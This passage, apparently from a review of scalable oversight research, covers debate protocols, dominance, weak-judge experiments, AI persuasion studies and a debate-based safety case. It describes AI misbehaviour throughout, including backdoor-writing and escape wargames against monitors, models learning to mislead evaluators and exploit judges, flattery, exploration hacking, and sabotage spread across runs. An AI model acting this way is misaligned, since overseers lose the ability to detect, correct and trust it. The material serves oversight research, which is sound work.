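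In the resulting equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly, where *ε* is now the error level the developers aim for. With *ε* = 1%, *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, she is right more than 95% of the time. But this requires her to know the answer to every subclaim on all but about 1 question in 25,600, and her arguments must be stable equally often. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge can still reward the wrong side on a particular question.

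The theorem requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, by a factor whose bound grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. Going from 2 subclaims to 10 multiplies the bound by about 17 million, so Alice would have to consider the 90 studies a few at a time. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. Nobody could run the procedure that the proof uses to find the strategy, because each step needs the correct answers. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

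### Ruling out delicate arguments

A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes several of these limitations. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can check it.

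In the drug example, Alice says that 60 of the 90 studies support her. If her conclusion is false, at most 45 of them really do, so at least 15 of the 60 are false. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If the debate has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4, he catches her with a probability of at least

(1/4)³ = 1/64.

An honest Alice never loses, so the developers can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. After 293 debates, a false answer has less than a 1% chance of being accepted. Checking every study at every level would take 90³ = 729,000 human judgements.

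This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, without knowing which subclaims are false or anything about medicine.

The drawback is that Alice can lose even when she is right. If 46 of the 90 studies support the drug, her conclusion is true, but a single mistaken study would overturn it. Its sensitivity is 46, so a limit of 4 rules it out. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends so precisely on fuzzy human judgements. Mathematical proofs also depend on every step, and the 2025 paper suggests having a computer check proofs and using debate for the rest.

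Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To be right 90% of the time about a claim that depends on 100 separate judgements, Bob and the judge must together consult human judgement at least 80 times. Bob can handle most of these consultations himself by predicting what a person would say, as he does in doubly-efficient debate.

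The protocols require different relations between the judge and the two sides:

| Protocol | Judge | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Can check the last step in polynomial time | Can find the false claim at every turn, with unlimited computing power | Has unlimited computing power too |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Can check one disputed step | Can go through the written argument and predict human judgements | Can be any strength |
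| Prover-estimator debate | Can check the last subclaim | As Alice, knows the answer to every subclaim; as Bob, has more computing power than Alice | As Alice, has less computing power than Bob; as Bob, can be any strength |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Can check the last subclaim, over many debates | As Alice, knows the answers and has a stable argument; as Bob, understands how the subclaims combine | Can be any strength |

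### What dominance would require of a debate

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano suggests that debate might provide the family of overseers he is looking for. He hopes that a perfectly played debate of *n* rounds would dominate any fast computation with *n* − 1 rounds of moves and replies. A slightly longer debate could then oversee a shorter one.

In debate, the overseer is the judge together with the debaters, and the overseer's belief is the estimate the judge reaches after hearing them. This estimate dominates the agent's beliefs only if the manager would adopt it whatever she learned about those beliefs. Suppose the judge ends a debate 90% confident that some code is secure, and the manager then learns that both debaters put the chance at 10% and that the agent won with an obfuscated argument. If this lowers the manager's estimate below 90%, the debate doesn't meet the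 condition.

The manager must therefore believe that the debate would bring out anything useful the agent knows, or that the judge's confidence already allows for the chance that it won't. The judge must also know whatever the manager knows, or learn it from the debaters. Ruling out delicate arguments makes this harder. If the agent has checked all 46 studies and the manager trusts its work, she will believe its conclusion even though the agent lost the debate. A judge who treats the loss as evidence against the drug will be wrong in a way the manager can predict.

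Correctness under optimal play, unlike dominance, is a mathematical fact about a game between ideal players. It doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint, but it doesn't show how well real debaters play. Dominance concerns what the manager expects from the real procedure. She could trust debate because of its past results without any theorem, or accept the theorem and still distrust the debaters.

For example, suppose the manager thinks that 90% of debates are played well enough for the right side to win, and that the right side wins half of the others. She should then expect 95% of verdicts to be correct. If the judge is 95% confident in every verdict, that confidence is right on average. But if the manager could tell from the debaters' beliefs which debates they played badly, she should expect only half of those verdicts to be correct, while the judge is still 95% confident in them. Dominance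 then fails even though the theorem about optimal play is true. A safety case for debate therefore needs separate evidence about how real debaters and judges behave.

### Accepting a claim without understanding the system

A weak overseer can sometimes do without the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. They show that a single, untrusted system can be enough if the result doesn't depend on a small fraction of the human judgements behind it. Suppose the result stays the same unless more than 5% of those judgements are wrong. To change it, the system must falsify more than 5% of them, so 90 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing every false one. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the protocol also makes the system commit to its record before the checks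 begin. Developers might make a task robust in this way by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies a similar idea to a person deciding whether to accept a language model's claim. She can't see inside the model and doesn't assume that its explanation describes how it reached its answer. She asks for details and checks them, and each passed check adds evidence for the claim. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds.

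Multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, is a case where this works well. If the model claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, she can pick a random string of 0s and 1s and multiply both sides by it, which is much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. If the claim is false, this test exposes it at least half the time. Suppose she also makes a mistake in 1% of her checks. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most 51%, and a true one with a probability of at least 99%:

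| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 3.5% | at least 95% |
| 10 | at most 0.12% | at least 90% |

More checks make it less likely that she accepts a false claim, but also give her more chances to reject a true one by mistake. The limit on false claims holds however capable the model is and whatever it knows. It holds even if the model's answers influence which questions she asks next, provided that each check keeps its 51% limit after any conversation. The debate theorems treat human judgements as correct by definition, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who makes mistakes. But someone has to establish the 51% and 99% figures for each task. Their simulations used a second language model instead of a person, so they don't show how reliable people would be.

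Checks like these help only if each has a reasonable chance of exposing a false claim. In another of their examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. With 1,000 requirements and one conflict, each check has only a 0.1% chance of finding it, so she has the same difficulty as Bob has with an obfuscated argument.

The checks also cover only the claim under review. Suppose the model has information that the main speaker is about to cancel, but the organiser's records don't show it. The schedule has no conflicts and passes every check, so the organiser is right to accept the model's claim. But if she is rewarding the model for a useful schedule, she also needs to know about the cancellation.

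## Experiments on capability gaps and misplaced trust

The theorems about debate assume ideal players and a judge who gets the last step right. Real overseers make mistakes, and experiments can measure how their success changes as the system they oversee becomes more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to plot the overseer's chance of success against the gap in ability between overseer and system.

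### Measuring the gap

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, who plays the overseer, and a *Houdini*, who tries to get past the Guard. Language models play both roles. From the results of every pairing, each model gets two *Elo scores*, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. Elo scores come from chess, and only the difference between them matters. If the Guard's score is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

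1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same score as the Houdini wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11.

These scores measure skill at only one game, so the researchers used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, as a rough measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increased, then level off once the model had nothing left to learn. They first checked this on a counting game in which players take turns adding at most four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' scores roughly followed the expected shape.

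The four games meant to resemble oversight gave quite different results:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the true answer | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
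| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdinis improved quickly, Guards hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in five simulated months | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

The gap of 400 is in general ability, so it can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. A judge who tossed a coin would win half her debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance, whereas a Guard who played at random would almost never win the other three games. Debate's higher figure is therefore poor evidence that a judge this far behind the debaters can tell who is right.

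The percentages are also estimates from fitted lines, which the researchers assumed would continue without levelling off. This assumption matters most for backdoor code, where even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the games they played against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% estimate depends on Houdinis continuing to improve faster than Guards.

### Several small steps

The same paper models *nested oversight*, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. The stronger system then becomes the trusted system and oversees the next. Amplification also depends on a series of small steps. If every step has to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

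Whether small steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both have equal general ability. Suppose the target system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side, and a Guard is 700 points better at the game than a Houdini of equal general ability. With one step, the Guard is 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of success. With two equal steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. Six steps give the best chance, 76%, and with ten it falls to 73% because there are more steps that can fail.

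If the game favours neither side, dividing the gap into smaller steps lowers the Guard's chance of success. With a gap of 400, the Guard has a 9% chance of succeeding in one step, but only a 6% chance of getting through two steps of 200. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case. Small steps therefore help only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight when the two systems have similar ability. Irving and colleagues make a similar assumption when they say that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

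The calculation treats the steps as independent, but if the first overseer misses a flaw that makes the second system a worse overseer, later steps may fail for the same reason. It also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won a game against it, whereas the experiments only tested single games between models prompted to play a role.

Developers may also need oversight to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight had a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control would fall to one half after about 69 rounds. At the 48.3% failure rate estimated for debate, that would take about one round.

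### What an Elo gap leaves out

In the backdoor game, more capable models had higher Elo scores as Houdinis, meaning they won more often, because they were better at programming rather than better at deception. To win, the Houdini must write a backdoor that passes the program's ordinary tests, produces a wrong output on an input the Houdini has chosen, and escapes the Guard's notice. If the backdoor doesn't work, the Houdini loses even if the Guard notices nothing. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than working backdoors written by less capable models.

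A third model, the narrator, determined what happened in each month of the wargames and whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the narrator included the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. A Guard's score partly measures how well its plans suited the narrator's tendencies.

An Elo gap also doesn't measure which facts each side knows. Suppose two overseers each catch 900 of 1,000 backdoors. The first overseer's misses follow no pattern, while the second misses all 100 backdoors that involve dates. Both would have the same score against Houdinis that choose their backdoors at random, but a Houdini that learned about the second overseer's weakness could beat her every time. The beginner whose colleague told her about the library's fault would have a low score even though she knew the fact that mattered.

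### Where a weak judge's accuracy comes from

Early debate experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate could help judges in these experiments, but that the advantage shrank when judges could read the text too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge had less ability than the debaters rather than less information. The early successes may therefore have come largely from debaters passing on evidence.

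Elasky and colleagues removed that advantage. A stronger model proposed a solution to a problem, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions that only the proposer had argued for, a procedure called *consultancy*. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. The researchers scored the judges with a measure that gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

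| Task | Debater and its solve rate | Judge and its solve rate | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
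| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, counting only the transcripts the researchers reviewed. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

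The gap in solve rates doesn't predict which judges benefit from debate. It is 8.5 points in the first row and 8.7 in the second, but debate helped only the first judge. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to fully separate these two conditions from each other or from general ability.

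In the successful pairings, debate made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve wrong solutions. This error matters most for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the agent for it. But the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so their accuracy came mostly from the critic. Most of the critic's mistakes were wrong solutions it approved. If neither copy of the stronger model notices a fault, the judge will probably miss it too.

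Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Verdicts were the same with or without further rounds of argument 94% to 99% of the time. One objection was usually enough for a judge who could check it, so the judges didn't need the long disputes that the theorems rely on.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried letting the experts settle their disagreement before the judge decides. They gave two strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In ordinary debate, each model defended its first answer. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement turned, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's at every turn. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges. Their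 average accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| A disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than chance, since a coin toss between the experts' first answers would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, by up to 27.5 points, though it did 6.8 points worse on one set of very hard questions. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

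The weak judges added almost nothing to the experts' discussion. The experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and by the researchers' count the judge then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. The more accurate expert in each pair averaged 64.6% before any discussion, above the 62.1% the judges reached afterwards. Discussion improved on the better expert's first answers for one pair of experts but made the result much worse for the other.

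Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and say that both their method and debate are vulnerable if the experts aren't. A judge who nearly always accepts a consensus can't guard against two agents that agree on a false answer.

### Human and AI judges

People may use debates differently than weak models do. The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* became more accurate after a debate. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a true general belief about the topic, and the rest started with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim for three rounds of up to 100 words each.

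The experimenters ran the same debates with AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

Debate helped some AI judges overcome a false general belief that the experimenters had given them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The judges may have faced conflicting instructions, since their prompt told them both to hold a view and to give it up if the reasons against it were strong enough.

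People benefited from debate and the small models didn't, even though people were presumably furthest behind the debaters on these topics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger gap always makes oversight harder. The paper suggests that debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large, but its experiments didn't vary the gap directly, and people differ from small models in ways other than ability.

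Using several human judges also helped. When small groups voted, with votes weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the verdict did not improve accuracy further. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time.

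### Confidence and correctness

An overseer's confidence is useful only if it is higher when she is right. Human judges who had read a debate met this condition up to a point. Overall, 61.3% of their judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the judgements had a stated confidence of at least 85, and a quarter of those were wrong. Consultancy, by contrast, made people more confident without making them more accurate.

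The expert models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy. They rated their confidence as high, medium or low, which the researchers converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The researchers then scored the models by the average squared difference between this number and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). They describe the models as well calibrated when the models kept or switched to the right answer, with scores of about 0.1, and badly calibrated otherwise, with scores of about 0.5. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so its stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers.

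Training on people's approval can widen the gap between seeming right and being right. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make models better at convincing evaluators without making their answers correct more often. The feedback itself appears to be one cause. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training an AI to satisfy a learned model of those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was so flattering it was unreliable.

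Training debaters against an AI judge can have a similar effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites two studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but that debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. An overseer's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to her accuracy once the agent has adapted to her.

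### Persuasion by AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) bears on how easily a capable agent could win over a human overseer. The study compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On questions of British policy, 56 elite competitive debaters moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who chatted about something else. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

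The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

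Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But a reward usually depends on what the overseer thinks when she gives it, so even an effect that lasts an hour could distort training.

A change of opinion on a policy question isn't necessarily a mistake, so the results on factual claims are more worrying for oversight. Across groups of conversations, persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). The people being persuaded were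 survey participants in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and an overseer with time to look things up might do better.

Limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, removed its advantage over the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This gives some support to Christiano's idea of restricting what each person in HCH can see, since a shorter message contains less that could persuade them. But the experiment showed only that the limits made the AI less persuasive, not that they made people better at recognising false claims.

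### What a test of dominance would have to measure

Most experiments with weak judges measure how often an overseer, with whatever help she has, reaches the right answer, so they are evidence about whether she is actually superior to the agent on those tasks. The persuasion study and the confidence ratings are evidence about ordinary trust, meaning whether someone believes what she has heard. Neither kind of result shows whether the overseer dominates the agent, because that depends on what she would think after also learning about the agent's beliefs.

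Ordinary trust in an AI's message can disappear when a person learns the AI's own estimate. Suppose someone is 40% confident that a policy will reduce emissions, and a conversation with an AI raises her confidence to 70%. She then learns that the AI's own estimate is 20%, and returns to 40%. She trusted the message only while she didn't know the AI's estimate, which isn't enough for dominance, because dominance requires trust that would survive learning it.

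It is also not enough for the overseer to be more accurate than the agent, because the agent's opinion can still add information. Suppose the overseer judges 100 answers, is 90% confident each time and is right about 90 of them. The agent is right about only 80, including 5 of the 10 that the overseer gets wrong. The two then disagree about 20 answers, and the overseer is right about 15 of those. An overseer who knows this should lower her confidence from 90% to 75% whenever they disagree.

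A direct test could work as follows:

1. The experimenters choose questions whose answers they know and the overseer doesn't, such as whether a program contains a fault they planted.
2. They record the agent's beliefs in several ways, using its answers, its choices and its internal activity.
3. The overseer gives a probability for each question, with the help of amplification or debate.
4. The manager sees the overseer's probability and gives her own. She then learns something about the agent's beliefs and answers again.
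5. The experimenters compare all these probabilities with the true answers.

The fourth step tests the manager's trust in the overseer. If her answer moves away from the overseer's after she learns about the agent, dominance fails from her viewpoint. The fifth step tests whether her trust is reasonable by checking whether the agent's beliefs predict the overseer's errors.

Experiments like that of Elasky and colleagues already provide some of the necessary information. Their critic is a copy of the proposer, so its opinion of a solution roughly indicates what the proposer would believe if it checked its own work. Researchers could test whether that opinion predicts the judge's errors after a debate. They would still need a second way to work out what the proposer believes, because a critic can also conceal what it knows.

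The experimenters would have to repeat the test after training the agent against the overseer, because the agent could find her weaknesses during training. Even then, passing would be limited evidence. With 400 programs in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small real difference. And if the overseer had a blind spot affecting 1 program in 10,000, a random sample of 800 would have only about an 8% chance of including an example.

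## Whose belief a safety case can rest on

Developers have to decide whether to train or release an agent even when careful experiments may leave them unsure how good its overseer is. A *safety case* sets out the grounds for that decision in a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Researchers at Anthropic use a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute that also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". They doubt that anyone can guarantee real-world safety mathematically, so they would like the argument to establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

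Whether an argument is compelling depends on what the reader already believes, even though its validity does not. A safety case that relies on dominance has a further problem of this kind, because whether an overseer dominates an agent also depends on whose viewpoint is used.

### Engineers, users and regulators

Suppose the overseer gives each of 100 changes a 0.95 chance of being secure, while the agent's internal activity implies 0.6. The company's engineers have records of 5,000 earlier disagreements like this, in which the agent's estimate added no information to the overseer's, so they expect 95 of the changes to be secure. A regulator who hasn't seen the records thinks the agent's estimate adds some information, and expects only 80 to be secure. On this question, the overseer passes the test if it is judged by the engineers' beliefs but fails if it is judged by the regulator's.

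Christiano accepts this consequence in *Towards formalizing universality*. His definition could show that Google's engineers believe their AI serves its users reasonably well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. He points out that this is true of any product. The engineers could design the AI to defer to the user's beliefs, but somebody would still have to judge whether it does so properly. The comparison with other products is less reassuring if a failure would harm people who never chose to use the system.

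Showing the regulator the records would settle the matter if they were the only difference between her and the engineers. But she might interpret them differently, for instance because she thinks the earlier disagreements were about easier code. She might also know something the engineers don't, such as a confidential report that attackers have broken an encryption method. An overseer must know everything the regulator knows to dominate the agent from her viewpoint, so an overseer who hasn't read the report can't do so. This requirement becomes harder to meet as the regulator's knowledge grows.

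### Judging from a less informed viewpoint

Christiano considers judging the overseer from an "impoverished" viewpoint, which lacks some of our knowledge. He might need such a viewpoint for a version of HCH that restricts what each person can see. He also thinks any proof that an AI will behave well would probably have to start from one, because nobody could write everything we know into a proof.

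Wei Dai objected that the sensible default is not to trust beliefs based on less knowledge than you have, and that Christiano had given no reason to make an exception. If such beliefs give no reason to expect the agent to trick the overseer, the agent may be unable to, or the beliefs may rest on too little knowledge to reveal the trick.

Christiano replied with an example. Suppose he convinced you that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect good results from a certain AI. He thinks you should be "pretty happy" with that. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that your knowledge of chemistry would have let you predict, but he thinks that overall you should expect no safety problem.

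Whether he is right depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose a company rewards an agent for cheap cleaning plans, and the overseer doesn't know that bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas. Few plans picked at random would mix the two, but if the cheapest plan does, training will lead the agent to choose it. Anyone who also lacks this fact will expect no problem. Someone who knows chemistry could check the plans separately, but this works only for knowledge that people have and realise they left out.

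Christiano said an overseer who passes the test from an impoverished viewpoint "may or may not be OK". He also saw a risk of circularity, because somebody has to judge whether the impoverished viewpoint is good enough, and that judgement needs a viewpoint too. He blamed his definition and hoped a better one would avoid viewpoints altogether, probably by specifying when a belief is *justified*. The regulator and the engineers could then ask whether the agent had good grounds for its 0.6, instead of whether each of them thought so. But he noted that philosophers had worked on very similar problems for a long time without making the kind of progress he needed, and he saw no immediate way to start.

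### A safety case for debate

An argument about the agent's error rate keeps any viewpoint out of the definition, because the rate is the same whoever measures it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent is slightly better than people at the work and runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, collect something like a research paper and reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

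The developers train the agent through debate, with prover-estimator debate as the intended protocol, and keep training it while it works. The case makes four main claims, each of which depends on further premises:

| Claim | Premise | What the premise concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The debaters play nearly as well as they could | Good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power | Mathematics | A proof |
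| | Further training brings little improvement | The debaters' actual ability | Results during training |
| | The debaters aren't avoiding better strategies | The debaters' actual ability | No reliable test yet |
| 2. Debaters who play this well are usually right | The debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one | Mathematics | A proof |
| | An exhaustive debate would usually give true answers | Expectation | Theoretical arguments |
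| | The judge makes few systematic errors | The overseer's actual ability | Trial debates with known answers |
| | Small errors along the way don't change the answer | The arguments themselves | None offered yet |
| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Continued training corrects the agent as conditions change | The agent's actual behaviour | Checks on the training set-up |
| 4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes at least a certain number of bad actions | Expectation | Experts' analysis of possible attacks |
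| | The agent won't take that many in one run | The agent's actual behaviour | A calculation from the error rate |

Under the first claim, the main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a debater avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater, Bob, further while keeping the other, Alice, fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But Bob might be holding back too, and they say they don't yet know how to rule this out. They also call their reason for focusing on exploration hacking "mostly a hunch".

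The second claim compares the real debate with an exhaustive one, in which a judge would consider every branch of every possible argument. Nobody could run such a debate to check that its answers are true, so that premise is an expectation. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. A falsehood may also be easy to defend, for example if a debater changes the meaning of a word between subclaims and the judge, who sees only the last step, doesn't notice.

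The overseer's ability matters most here. In this plan, a model that simulates human judgement decides the debates, so both the people and the simulation must be free of large systematic errors. Developers could test the people in areas with known answers, such as mathematics, but good results there may not carry over to research plans. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

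The third claim relies on retraining the agent often enough to limit the damage from any change in its behaviour. If one bad decision loses at most 100 points and the developers retrain after every 50 decisions, the agent can lose at most 5,000 points before they can correct it. This does not help if a single decision can be catastrophic.

For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 10 bad actions. A run would then contain 2 bad actions on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more is about 1 in 25,000. But a 1% error rate over 100 runs allows 200 bad actions, and an agent could concentrate them in 20 runs with 10 in each, so the average alone doesn't rule out sabotage. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to make coordination between runs harder, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system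 might coordinate without communicating.

An engineer and a regulator could check the proofs and the trial debates together, even if they disagreed about the agent. They could still disagree about the exhaustive debate or how many actions sabotage requires, so the case still depends on the viewpoint of the person assessing it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internal workings.

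### The standard of an ideal human

Google DeepMind uses the term *amplified oversight* for methods that use AI to help people judge AI. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, these methods aim to provide a signal as good as the one a human overseer could give if she understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on the right decision. For example, she would understand why AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, chose a move and then decide whether the move was good.

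This standard compares the real overseer with an ideal version of a human overseer, whereas dominance compares the overseer with the agent from the manager's viewpoint. This standard therefore doesn't depend on whether the manager trusts the agent's estimates, but it may depend on which human we imagine. Two people could understand the same reasons, reflect for years and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Nobody can observe the ideal human's judgement, just as nobody can observe the exhaustive debate. The method reduces hard questions to easier ones that Google DeepMind's researchers "hypothesize can be supervised", so it too rests partly on an expectation. Developers can test the result only where they have another way to find the right answer.

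### A guarantee on the rate of harm

Another approach is to limit how often the agent causes harm, without asking anyone to trust the overseers' beliefs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rule for choosing among an agent's proposed actions. One of them is always a cautious *baseline*, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, who may be much weaker than the agent, score each action. The total difference between an action's scores and the baseline's is its penalty, Δ. If *U* is how much the agent values an action, the rule picks the action with the highest

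*U* − *λ*Δ,

where *λ* sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose the agent values a thorough patch at 1 and a minimal baseline patch at 0.3, and the thorough patch has a penalty of 0.4. If *λ* is 1, the thorough patch scores 0.6 and wins. If *λ* is 2, it scores 0.2 and the minimal patch wins.

After each action, someone records a loss ℓ, which here is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The rule then changes *λ* by *η*(ℓ − *α*), where *α* is the rate of harm the developers will tolerate and *η* is the step size. If *α* is 5% and *η* is 0.3, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when 1 action in 20 is harmful.

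The guarantee comes from adding up these changes. After *n* actions with a total loss of *L*, *λ* has moved from its starting value *λ*₀ by *η*(*L* − *αn*). But *λ* can't rise without limit. Above some level *λ*_safe, the rule always chooses the baseline, which causes no loss, so *λ* falls again. It therefore never exceeds *λ*_safe + *η*, provided it doesn't start above that level, and

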